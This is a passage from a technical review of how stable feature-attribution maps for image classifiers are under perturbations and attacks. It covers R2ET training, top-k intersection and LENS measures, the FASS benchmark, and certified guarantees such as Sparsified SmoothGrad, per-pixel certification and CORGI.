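The first extra term widens the gaps between selected and unselected pixels, and the second reduces curvature. A variant called R2ET-mm widens only a limited number of gaps near the cutoff. Chen and colleagues use a first-order approximation to prove that their objective is equivalent to a form of adversarial training. Adversarial training itself is much slower because it has to search for a damaging perturbation of each training image at every step.

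They tested it with an attack that lowers the sum of the gaps. The table gives the percentage of the top $k$ features that remained in the top $k$ after the attack, with $k$ = 8 for the first three datasets, which are tabular, and $k$ = 50 for the others. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ADHD and BP contain graphs.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
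| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Smoother units | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| Low curvature only | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Fast adversarial training | 68.4 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 72.0 |
| Wide gaps only, all pairs | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| Wide gaps only, near the cutoff | 93.5 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 81.6 | 77.7 | 64.2 | 72.4 |
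| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| R2ET-mm | 87.8 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 78.0 | 58.8 | 73.8 |

R2ET and R2ET-mm are far more stable than ordinary training on the two image datasets, but reducing curvature alone works almost as well. The best version of R2ET scores only 0.5 points higher on MNIST and 0.9 higher on CIFAR-10. The gap term makes a clearer difference on ADHD. No version is best on every dataset, and on Bank both full versions do worse than ordinary training. The researchers attribute such failures to optimising a bound on thickness rather than thickness itself.

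The CIFAR-10 results support widening only the gaps near the cutoff, which reached 77.7%, compared with 67.3% for widening all the gaps and 66.5% for ordinary training. On MNIST, the two ways of widening gaps worked about equally well.

The poor results for adversarial training are weak evidence against it, because the researchers used a faster version that takes a single step to find each perturbation. They also ran an attack that maximised the Euclidean distance between maps. On ADHD, the ordinary model kept 81.1% of its top features under this attack, compared with 45.5% under the ranking attack. Someone who tried only the distance attack would have thought the model much more stable than it was.

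A later version, *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. R2ET resolves near-ties by training a different model, so it does not help someone who has to explain a finished one. If two parts of an object are equally good evidence, the penalty also pushes the new model to prefer one of them.

### Reading top-k intersection

A top-k intersection is hard to interpret without the value expected by chance. Two random sets of $k$ pixels from $n$ share $k/n$ of their pixels on average. For 1,000 pixels out of 50,176, that is about 2%, so an overlap of 30% is poor but far from random. The overlap expected by chance rises to 37.5% for three regions out of eight and 75% for six out of eight.

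To compare results with different $k$ or image sizes, one can rescale the overlap so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

$$\frac{\text{overlap} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

In the running example, a top-3 overlap of 2/3 becomes 0.47. If two sets of six regions differ in one region, their overlap of 5/6 becomes only 0.33.

Some papers report Jaccard overlap instead, which divides the number of shared pixels by the number that appear in either set. It is lower than the intersection percentage unless the sets are identical or share no pixels. An intersection of 50% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 33%.

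### Tolerating shifts of a pixel or two

Kamath and colleagues object that top-k intersection penalises trivial shifts. If every selected pixel moves one place to the right, the intersection can fall sharply, although a viewer would hardly notice the change. This makes random noise look like a strong attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, noise alone reduced the average top-100 intersection of Integrated Gradients maps to 0.54.

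Their alternative measures, called LENS, count a pixel as preserved if a selected pixel in the other map lies close to it. Let $S$ be the original selected set, $T$ the new one, and $N_w(S)$ all the pixels in squares of width $2w+1$ centred on the pixels of $S$. Then

$$\text{LENS-prec} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS-recall} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

With $w$ = 0, recall and precision both equal the top-k intersection. With $w$ = 1, a pixel may move to any of its eight neighbours and still count as a match. Recall and precision can then differ a lot. If the new pixels all fall in one corner of the original area, each is near an old one, so recall is 100%, but most of the old pixels have no new pixel nearby, so precision is low.

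Kamath and colleagues applied the top-k attack to ordinary models and compared the Integrated Gradients maps from before and after the attack. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the top-100 intersection was near 40%, while LENS-prec with $w$ = 1 was above 90%, so most of the pixels that left the top 100 were replaced by neighbouring ones.

Part of that rise comes from the measure itself. Two random sets of 100 pixels in a 28 by 28 image have an intersection of about 13%, but they score about 69% on LENS with $w$ = 1. After rescaling for chance, the improvement is still substantial, from about 0.31 to at least 0.68.

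The paper's second proposed change is to select pixels that are spread out. Top-k-div takes the highest-scoring pixel, rules out those in the square around it, takes the highest of those that remain, and continues until it has $k$ pixels. If A to H lay side by side, the top three with $w$ = 1 would be A, C and E. This procedure doesn't always find the spread-out set with the highest total score, although the paper claims it does. If three neighbouring pixels in a row score 5, 6 and 5 and all others score 0, then with $k$ = 2 and $w$ = 1 it takes the 6 and a 0, for a total of 6, while the two 5s would total 10.

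Chance matters even more with wider squares. The table shows the reported results for random noise on ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, along with calculated values for two random sets of 1,000 pixels.

| Attribution method | Top-k intersection | LENS-recall, $w$ = 3 | The same with top-k-div |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
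| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Two random sets | 0.02 | 0.62 | above 0.62 |

The score for Integrated Gradients rises from 0.26 to 0.71, but 0.71 is much closer to chance. The score for LRP is below chance, probably because its top pixels cluster and their squares cover less of the image. The last column is hardest to interpret because the 7 by 7 squares around 1,000 spread-out pixels can cover up to 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels, so even an unrelated set could score highly.

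High LENS scores may also partly reflect the lack of a good attack. Kamath and colleagues modified the attack to lower LENS directly, but the new version lowered it less than the original did. Their survey also calls for caution. They asked people to compare original and perturbed maps for flower photographs, and report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS. But they counted an answer in favour of LENS if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both related to the image, or preferred the perturbed map, and in favour of top-k intersection only if the person preferred the original map.

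Whether a shift is tolerable depends on the claim being made. A one-pixel shift in a 224 by 224 photograph doesn't matter if the claim is that the model used a dog's ear. In a 28 by 28 image of a digit, one pixel is equivalent to eight in the photograph, relative to image width, and may be half the width of a stroke. In a medical scan, one pixel could separate a thin fracture from healthy bone.

Kamath and colleagues also tested two ways of training more stable models: ordinary adversarial training, which aims to protect predictions, and training with a penalty for changes in Integrated Gradients. Both made the attributions more stable on four small datasets, whether measured by top-k intersection or LENS, but the advantage mostly disappeared on ImageNet. Under random noise, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a lower top-k intersection than the ordinary one for plain gradients (0.17 against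 0.38) and Integrated Gradients (0.19 against 0.26). For DeepLIFT, its top-k intersection was higher.

### Everyday changes that keep the prediction

Photographs in use also undergo much larger changes than invisible noise. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, April 2026) introduced FASS, a benchmark with five such changes: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, strong random noise and heavy JPEG compression. FASS discards every image pair whose predicted class changes, because a map for "dog" and a map for "cat" ought to differ.

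They tested four attribution methods on four networks and about 70,000 images from three datasets. FASS averages three measures: structural similarity, rank correlation rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation, and the Jaccard overlap of the top 100 scores. On ImageNet, the results were:

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Top-100 Jaccard | FASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
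| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The four methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets. Grad-CAM preserved the overall ranking of pixels almost perfectly but kept only about half of its top 100 (a Jaccard overlap of 0.314), so a stable map does not guarantee a stable selection.

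Ties probably explain much of this. Enlarging Grad-CAM's coarse grid creates near-ties around the highest point, and LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. FASS ranks colour channels separately and LIME uses about 100 superpixels per image, so an average superpixel has about 1,500 tied values, but the selection has only 100 places.

Another problem with the rotation test is that FASS compares the two maps position by position without rotating the second one back. A 15-degree rotation shifts a point that is 100 pixels from the centre by about 26 pixels, so a map that correctly follows the object looks unstable. This weakens the finding that geometric changes disrupt attributions more than changes in brightness or noise do (0.497 against 0.557 on the combined score).

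Few pairs survived the filter:

| Change | Average share of pairs that kept the prediction |
|---|---|
| Noise | 34.5% |
| Rotation | 30.9% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% |
| Brightness | 0.8% |
| Shift | 0.1% |

Without the filter, most comparisons would have involved two different predicted classes. But some of the published figures contradict one another. The paper gives an average survival rate of 63.3% for ImageNet, but even the highest rates it reports for the five changes average 41%. It also reports at least 553 pairs kept in every condition, but the highest rate for shifts, 0.6%, would leave at most 240 of the 40,000 ImageNet images. For one dataset, the researchers replaced the network's final layer and apparently didn't train the new one, which would make the predicted classes arbitrary. The ranking of the methods is more believable than their exact scores.

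Filtering also limits the result to images that keep their prediction. Images that keep it after a large change are likely to be easy for the model to classify, so the maps may be less stable for the images that were filtered out. A pair also passes the filter if the top class stays the same, even if its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40.

### What a robustness score should reward

A map that changes after a small edit may accurately reflect a change in how the model responds to its input. Ghorbani and colleagues say of their own attack that the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the edited image, and that the network itself is fragile. A score that always rewards unchanged maps would penalise the method for a property of the model.

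In December 2025, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, proposed comparing maps only for images that the model itself treats as similar. Their definition requires

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

where $F_y$ is the model's raw score for the predicted class before conversion to a probability. Here $\delta$ is a limit on the difference in output, not a change to the image. Their robustness score, OSR, is the average Euclidean distance between the map for the original image and the maps for such similar images. Lower is better.

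To produce the similar images, they trained a separate generative network for each photograph on about 1,500 copies of it. Training took 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about 3 minutes for a chest X-ray. They argue that adding noise is a poor substitute. In one test, uniform noise of up to 0.05 made the model misclassify about half of the images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised that to 85%.

Kiourti and colleagues then compared a well-trained and a badly trained model on each of three datasets. An existing sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the two models. For example, Integrated Gradients came last on the good CIFAR-10 model and fourth on the bad one. OSR ranked the methods the same way for both models, which the researchers take as evidence that it measures the attribution method rather than the model.

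That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because OSR uses the distance between raw maps. Dividing all of a method's scores by ten would make it look ten times as robust without changing any pixel's rank, so the methods could keep the same order because some produce smaller scores. The limit on output differences is also loose. The examples use $\delta$ = 5, and if the other classes' raw scores stay the same, a drop of 5 in one class's raw score can reduce its probability from 0.99 to 0.40. The loss function as printed also penalises generated images whose raw score has dropped by less than $\delta$, although the definition allows any difference up to $\delta$.

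The principle is still useful, although equal outputs don't prove that the model used the same evidence. Two photographs of a dog, one with its head hidden and the other with its legs hidden, could get the same score for "dog", but their maps should differ. Requiring similar images as well as similar outputs reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest faithfulness score, while Integrated Gradients was less robust and more faithful. They ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness.

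### A test protocol

The following procedure tests one selection for one model and image. If the attribution method draws random samples, the first step is to measure how much the selected set varies between runs on the unchanged image. Only variation beyond that amount can be credited to the input changes.

1. Fix the cutoff rule before looking at any perturbed maps, and include a few neighbouring values of $k$. For A to H, this could be the top 3 to the top 6.
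2. Choose changes that match the claim. Random noise of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels tests invisible differences. Compression, brightness and small shifts test ordinary handling. If someone might tamper with the image, add a deliberate attack.
3. Make at least 100 random versions at each noise level. Discard those that change the predicted class or move its probability by more than, say, five percentage points, and report how many remain. If fewer than half do, the result describes only the changes that the model happens to tolerate.
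4. Explain the same class in every version. After a shift or rotation, move the map back before comparing it, and leave out any area that has no counterpart in the original.
5. Report the average and the lowest top-k intersection, next to the value expected by chance. If a shift of a pixel or two doesn't matter for the claim, add both LENS measures with $w$ = 1 and calculate chance values for those too, ideally by comparing maps of unrelated images.
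6. For each pixel that enters the selected set, record how far its original score was below the lowest selected score. D falls short by 0.01 in a top-3 cut and H by 0.41. Entrants like D point to near-ties, while entrants like H mean that the map itself has changed.
7. In a deliberate attack, target the pairs nearest the cutoff instead of the sum of all scores. Start from several random points and record the smallest change that alters the set. A failed attack proves little, since a better one might succeed, and only a certified bound can rule that out.

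If the top-3 intersection for regions A to H averages 0.7, the top-6 intersection stays at 1, and every region that newly enters the top 3 is D, E or F, then the instability is confined to the near-tied group, and showing all six regions would be safe for the changes tested. If G or H sometimes enters the top 6, a wider cutoff won't solve the problem, and the caption should give the size of change at which this first happened.

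## Averaging and certifying the selection

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate covers every input change up to a stated size, including changes nobody has tried. The most general certificates come from averaging attribution maps over many noisy copies of the image.

### Sparsified SmoothGrad

Levine and colleagues adapted SmoothGrad so that they could prove such a guarantee. Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, works like this:

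1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in the image.
2. Calculate the gradient map of the noisy copy and take absolute values.
3. Set the largest fraction $\tau$ of the scores to one and the rest to zero.
4. Repeat with fresh noise $q$ times and average the binary maps.

A pixel's final score is therefore the fraction of noisy copies in which it is selected. A second cut then selects the top K pixels by averaged score. The two cuts can keep different percentages of pixels. In the paper, the example maps keep the top 10% in each copy, while the ImageNet certificates apply to the top 20% of the average.

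Averaging gives the highest scores to pixels that pass the first cut in the most copies, even if they pass narrowly. A pixel that barely reaches the top 10% in every copy scores 1, while a pixel with by far the highest gradient in 60% of copies and a low one in the rest scores 0.60.

Averaging zeros and ones also creates exact ties. An average of $q$ zeros and ones can take only $q + 1$ values, so 50 copies give at most 51 distinct scores for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image. Even 8,192 copies leave an average of 18 values per score. Ties are therefore unavoidable for the binary form at this image size, although Levine and colleagues remark in a proof that ties in smoothed scores will be very unlikely. The guarantee still holds, but anyone who selects pixels from the averaged map needs a rule for ties.

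A relaxed form keeps some of the differences between the original scores. In each copy, it sets scores in the top fraction $\gamma$ to 1, sets those outside the top fraction $\tau$ to 0, and divides the scores in between by the lowest score in the top fraction $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ = 1/8 and $\tau$ = 1/2, a copy with the scores of regions A to H would give A a value of 1, B 0.58, C 0.57, D 0.56 and the other four 0. Levine and colleagues introduced this form partly because the binary map has no usable gradient, so it can't be tested with gradient-based attacks.

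### The pairwise guarantee

Noisy copies of two very similar images come from almost the same distribution, so a score between 0 and 1 has similar averages over the two sets of copies, whatever network produces it. Levine and colleagues make this precise with $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an average into a z-score. Changing the input by a Euclidean distance of $\rho$ moves that z-score by at most $\rho/\sigma$.

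In the worst case, the higher score $s_i$ falls by that amount while the lower score $s_j$ rises by it. Pixel $i$ is certain to stay at or above pixel $j$ if

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge s_j$$

Suppose the scores of A to H are exact averages over noisy copies, with $\sigma$ = 0.15 and $\rho$ = 0.03. The guarantee covers any average of scores between 0 and 1, so it applies here even though these scores can't come from the binary method, whose scores add up to a whole number. Each z-score can move by up to 0.2, so the formula subtracts 0.4.

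| Region | Score | Lowest after the change | Highest after the change | Certain to stay above scores up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| E | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| F | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| G | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| H | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

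A stays above every other region, and B to F stay above G and H. The guarantee can't establish the order among B to F, because their possible ranges overlap almost completely.

Solving the formula for $\rho$ gives the largest input change that a pair is certain to withstand:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_i) - \Phi^{-1}(s_j)\right)$$

The limit is 0.059 for F and G but only 0.0019 for C and D. In a 224 by 224 image with values from 0 to 1, raising a single value by one brightness level changes the image by 0.0039, twice the limit for C and D. More noise would raise both limits if the average scores stayed the same, but it usually brings those averages closer together.

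### Certifying the overlap and the rank

Levine and colleagues use the pairwise guarantee to certify a minimum top-$K$ intersection. Their theorem guarantees that at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels remain in the top $K$ if the $i$th highest score is certain to stay above the score now ranked $2K - i$.

For the top 3 of A to H, $i$ = 1 passes because A stays above scores up to 0.81 and the fifth score is 0.49. But $i$ = 2 fails because B stays above scores only up to 0.36 and the fourth score is 0.50. The theorem therefore certifies one of the three regions. These ranges can't certify more, because a change could replace B and C with two of D, E and F.

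For the top 6, the theorem certifies five regions, because E stays above scores up to 0.34 and the seventh score is 0.20. Any two sets of six regions out of eight share at least four, so five is only one more than the minimum possible overlap.

The pairwise guarantee covers all six, since even F is certain to stay above G. The theorem misses the sixth because, for $i = K$, its indexing compares the $K$th score with itself, and no score strictly between 0 and 1 can pass that test. The proof supports a comparison with rank $2K - i + 1$ instead. With that correction, the theorem certifies all six of the top 6 but still only one of the top 3. On a full-resolution map, the difference of one rank hardly matters.

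Another result concerns single pixels. If a pixel's median rank over the noisy copies is within the top $\tau n$ of $n$ scores, its certified rank in the averaged map is at most

$$\frac{\tau n}{L(1/2)}, \qquad L(1/2) = \Phi\left(-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)$$

This works because the pixel averages at least 1/2, and the binary scores add up to $\tau n$, so at most $\tau n / L(1/2)$ pixels can average more than $L(1/2)$. With the settings above, $L(1/2)$ is 0.345, so a pixel that ranks in the top 10% in at least half of the copies is certain to stay in about the top 29%. For a tiny input change, $L(1/2)$ approaches 1/2, so the first cut should keep about $K/2$ pixels to certify membership of the top $K$. Users can choose $\tau$ on this basis.

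### The cost of sampling

Nobody can average over infinitely many noisy copies. To cover all $n$ scores at once with confidence $p$, Levine and colleagues allow for an estimation error of

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2n/(1-p)\right)}{2q}}$$

They subtract $c$ from the higher score before applying the formula and subtract it again from the result. With 150,528 scores, 95% confidence and SmoothGrad's default of 50 copies, $c$ is 0.395. One score would then have to lead another by at least 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the input barely changed. With 8,192 copies, $c$ falls to 0.031 and the minimum lead falls to about 0.06.

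The error is smaller for a map of eight regions because fewer scores need to be right at once. With 8,192 copies, the error is 0.019, and A to F are still certain to stay above G under an input change of 0.03. With 50 copies, the error is 0.24, and only A is certain to stay above G under the same change. Separating C from D would take about 115,000 copies even if the input did not change.

The error formula is conservative because it holds for every distribution of scores between 0 and 1. For binary scores, exact binomial limits would be tighter when a pixel is selected in nearly all or nearly none of the copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces part of the sampling for classifiers with an analytical approximation and reports certification nearly ten times as fast, but it certifies predicted classes, not attribution maps.

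### Why ordinary SmoothGrad gave empty guarantees

Even with 8,192 copies, Levine and colleagues obtained almost no guarantee for ordinary SmoothGrad when absolute gradients were scaled so that the largest was one. This is probably because outliers leave most scores so close to zero that the estimation error exceeds the gaps between them. With noise of 0.15 and a change of 0.03, a score must be at least about 0.10 to be certain of staying above even a score of zero.

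The relaxed form supports this explanation. Without clipping at the top ($\gamma$ = 0), its guarantees were also nearly empty, but setting only the top 1% of scores to one made them almost as strong as those of the fully binary form. A version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients did even worse, as expected, because squaring makes outliers more extreme. Its largest certificate covered 0.023% of the top 20%, or about seven of 30,100 values.

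Sparsification therefore earns its guarantee by discarding the sizes of the scores.

### Results on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The ImageNet tests used 64 images and a ResNet-50, with an input change of 0.03. Levine and colleagues report a guarantee that held for 60% of the images, and the other 40% had weaker guarantees. Sparsified SmoothGrad had useful guarantees under this measure, while ordinary SmoothGrad had practically none.

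The CIFAR-10 experiment tested the maps with attacks instead of certifying them. The relaxed form kept significantly more of its top 25% than ordinary SmoothGrad did, but no more than the version with squared gradients, which has no useful certificate. The overlap guaranteed by the relaxed form's certificates was much lower than the overlap that remained after large attacks.

However, the CIFAR-10 attack may have been weak. The researchers designed each perturbation on a separately trained version of the network with smooth units, and used 512 noisy copies of the image to attack maps made from 8,192. An attack aimed directly at the original network might have changed the maps more.

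An experiment on MNIST tested whether protecting a model's predictions also protects its attribution maps. Under an attack on plain gradient maps, an ordinary network kept 57.3% of the pixels in its top quarter, and a network trained adversarially to protect its predictions kept 58.5%. Two random sets of that size would share 25%. Training directly against changes in the map raised the overlap above 80% with only a slight loss of accuracy, but gave no certificate.

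*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training does make gradient maps more stable under Gaussian noise. The two findings are compatible, because random noise is a much weaker test than an attack on the map. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) constructs a reliable and a compromised model that have the same accuracy, calibration and coverage, but a certificate for their explanations distinguishes them.

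### Certifying individual pixels

An overlap certificate gives one number for the whole image. It might guarantee that 60% of the selected pixels will remain selected, but it doesn't identify which ones. Anani and colleagues instead certify each pixel separately by treating the binary map as a segmentation with two classes, "inside the top K%" and "outside".

They make a binary map for each noisy copy and record how often each pixel falls into each class. For an agreement threshold $\theta$ of at least one half, a pixel gets one of three marks:

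- *inside*, if it is in the top K% in more than a share $\theta$ of copies
- *outside*, if it is outside the top K% in more than a share $\theta$ of copies
- *undecided*, if neither class reaches the threshold.

Suppose noisy copies select A to H for the top 3 as often as the repeated runs did in the earlier example on selection frequency:

| Region | Inside the top 3 | Outside | Mark with $\theta$ = 0.75 |
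|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | inside |
| B | 77% | 23% | inside |
| C | 59% | 41% | undecided |
| D | 36% | 64% | undecided |
| E | 19% | 81% | outside |
| F | 9% | 91% | outside |
| G, H | 0% | 100% | outside |

The size of the guarantee follows from the same limit on z-scores. An agreement of 0.75 corresponds to a z-score of 0.674, and a change of size $R$ can lower it by at most $R/\sigma$. The pixel keeps its majority class as long as the z-score stays above zero, so

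$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\theta) = 0.15 \times 0.674 = 0.10$$

There is no factor of 2 here because each pixel is compared with a fixed 50% mark, not with another pixel that might move the other way.

The guarantee is slightly weaker than the paper's theorem suggests. The printed theorem states that a pixel's mark stays the same, but the calculation only ensures that the majority does. A pixel that is inside the selection in 76% of copies could fall to 51% after a change of 0.10, and anyone certifying the altered photograph again would mark that pixel as undecided.

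### How many copies a pixel certificate needs

Anani and colleagues used 100 noisy copies and allowed an error probability of 0.001. With so few copies, a single pixel has to fall into the same class in at least 89 of them to show that its true frequency exceeds 75%. A Bonferroni correction for eight regions raises this minimum to 91, so B and E in the table would become undecided and F would be borderline. Correcting for all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 map raises it to 96.

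This explains why no method could certify any pixels when they raised $\theta$ to 0.95. Even a pixel that fell into the same class in all 100 copies couldn't have passed, because a pixel with a true frequency of 95% would do so with probability 0.006, which exceeds 0.001. With the correction for a full map, passing would require at least 346 copies, with the pixel in the same class in all of them.

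The number of model runs depends on the attribution method. With RISE using 6,000 masks per map, certifying one image required 600,000 runs.

### Certificates and near-ties

The undecided mark helps identify near-ties, because pixels that keep moving in and out of the selection rarely reach 75% agreement. But it can fail when many pixels compete for few places. Suppose 500 pixels are tied for the top 100 places and noise determines which are selected. Each pixel is outside the top 100 in 80% of copies, so with enough copies the method marks all 500 as outside, even though every selected pixel comes from this group.

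If the ranking were completely random, each pixel would be outside the top 10% in 90% of copies, and the method would certify the entire image as outside. The share of certified pixels is therefore a poor measure of stability when K is small. At K = 50% or 30%, a random ranking leaves every pixel undecided, because no pixel is inside or outside the top K in at least 75% of copies.

It helps to compare the number of pixels marked inside with the number each copy selects. If every copy selects 5,000 pixels but the certificate marks only 200 as inside, the pixels filling the other 4,800 places vary too much between copies to certify, and the map should include a note saying this.

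### Twelve methods compared

Anani and colleagues certified 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets, VGG-11 and a vision transformer. They chose 100 images at random from those that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence, so the results may not apply to harder images. They tested each method at the input layer, where it scores pixels directly, and at the final spatial layer, whose coarse map they enlarged to the size of the image.

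At the input layer, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels at every size of input change, and LRP came second. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation (which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network), Integrated Gradients and input times gradient had shares close to zero. Anani and colleagues attribute this to the methods relying on the magnitude of the input. That may explain the results for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, which multiply gradients by input values. Plain gradients don't involve this multiplication, so rapid changes in the gradient itself are a more likely cause of their low share.

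They credit RISE's success to its random masks. The masks also start from a coarse 6 by 6 grid, which spreads the scores over large areas, so fine detail may have had little effect on the ranking.

Most methods did better at the final layer, where each score covers a large part of the image. For most methods, the share of certified pixels fell as the certified size of input change rose from 0.10 to 0.17 and 0.22. At 75% agreement, those two larger sizes require noise of about 0.25 and 0.33. RISE remained stable on the transformer, but the CAM-type methods did poorly. LRP and CAM itself weren't tested on it.

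To check whether certified pixels were in the right place, they used Certified GridPG, a version of the Grid Pointing Game. They joined four images of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and explained the class of one of them. The score is the share of pixels marked inside that lie in the correct image:

$$\text{Certified GridPG} = \frac{\text{inside pixels in the correct image}}{\text{inside pixels in the whole grid}}$$

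At the input layer, LRP, RISE and Occlusion reached nearly perfect scores at K = 10%, compared with 25% for chance. Part of the improvement at low K arises because the correct image fills only a quarter of the grid, so a method that certified every pixel in its top 50% could score no more than 50%.

The score also doesn't reflect how many pixels a method certifies. With a change of 0.10, plain gradients scored highest at the input layer of ResNet-18 although almost none of their pixels were certified. A few well-placed pixels are enough for a high score, so the score is of little use without the share of certified pixels. RISE and LRP offered the best balance between the score, the share of certified pixels, and the drop in the model's confidence when those pixels were removed.

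### Stable maps that contain no information

At the final layer of the convolutional networks, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation had some of the highest shares of certified pixels, but they located the correct image at about chance level. Their maps were grid-like patterns that changed little with the noise or the photograph.

Anani and colleagues attribute the patterns to max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest response in each small area. Exact ties may also contribute. ResNet-18 averages its last feature maps over all positions before it classifies, so the gradient with respect to a feature map is the same at every position, and all positions tie. If the software always breaks the tie in the same way, every noisy copy gives the same selection, and the certificate guarantees a selection made by the tie-breaking rule.

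Some of the example grids fit this explanation. At K = 50%, every pixel in the two methods' maps was marked outside. That can't happen if each copy selects exactly half the pixels, because the average pixel would then be inside in half the copies. The software probably dropped tied pixels at the cutoff. Checking for exact ties before certifying would reveal such maps.

### The size and scope of the guarantee

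If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.10 is tiny, equivalent to changing about 650 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level. Changing every value by one level, which nobody would notice, has a size of 1.5. For the guarantee to cover that change with 75% agreement, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 2.3, more than twice the full range from black to white. Saving a photograph as a JPEG, shifting it or brightening it will usually change it by more than the guarantee covers.

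The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed map, so it does not cover the original Grad-CAM map if a user certifies an image but displays that map instead. The smoothed map may also describe somewhat different behaviour, because noise of 0.15 moves a typical value by 38 brightness levels. A network not trained on such noise may respond to it in ways that have little to do with the clean photograph.

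Levine and colleagues' certificate compares the sampled map of the original image with the exact average map for the altered one. A user can't compute that average exactly, and estimating it by sampling adds a second error, which the certificate doesn't cover.

### Certificates for class activation maps

Certification can also work without noise. Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, calculate how far each CAM score can move. Their method, CORGI, passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. The top k is certain to stay the same if every selected pixel's lower limit is at least as high as every unselected pixel's upper limit. A binary search finds the largest input change for which this holds.

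The result covers the original CAM map and involves no sampling error. The tests used 48-by-48-pixel photographs of traffic signs and a network with four convolutional layers. For one "no entry" sign, the top 15 pixels were certified against changes of up to 0.0009 in every pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than a quarter of a brightness level, so any change to an 8-bit photograph would exceed it. An attack that could change each value by up to 0.002 replaced one of the 15 pixels, and an attack with a limit of 0.07 replaced 12.

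Over 200 images of two signs, excluding nine outliers, the smallest successful attack the researchers found was typically about five times the certified size. The true limit lies between the two. CORGI takes about a minute per image even on this small network, and its certified limits become too loose on large ones.

Gu and colleagues varied k from 1 to 50 on one image and found that both the certified size and the size of the smallest successful attack rose with the margin at the cutoff. They therefore suggest avoiding values of k where the margin is small.

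Their relaxed certificate handles near-ties by guaranteeing only that the original top k stay within a larger top $k_2$. If every score from A to H can move by up to 0.05, C could fall to 0.46 while D rises to 0.55, so the top 3 isn't certain. But G can't rise above 0.25, so A, B and C are certain to stay within the top 6. In their test, allowing a few extra places strengthened the certificate considerably. The caption could then read "the three highlighted regions will remain among the top six", which is often all a reader needs to know.

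### Certifying similarity instead of the selection

Some certificates cover the whole map rather than the selected set. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) averages maps over noise drawn uniformly from a ball around the image and certifies a minimum cosine similarity between the averaged maps before and after a change to the image. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two maps and is 1 when they are proportional.

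Like Euclidean distance, cosine similarity barely changes when two near-tied regions swap scores. Exchanging the scores of C and D lowers it only to 0.99995. Reversing the entire ranking, so that A scores 0.10 and H scores 0.90, still leaves it at 0.65. The best guarantees that Wang and Kong report are 0.64 for MNIST and 0.30 for an ImageNet network, and neither would rule out a complete reversal of A to H.

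The bound may also have a gap. Its formula matches a shift at right angles to the original map, but a shift of the same length that points partly backwards would reduce the similarity further. None of the 200,000 attacked MNIST images tested for each setting violated the bound, but attacks can't prove that it holds.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, averaging alone raised the top-k intersection after an attack from 0.47 to 0.53 for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary network. It lowered the intersection by about 0.03 on two of the three networks trained for robustness. Averaging is therefore most promising for a finished model that was not trained to have stable maps.

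### Recent extensions

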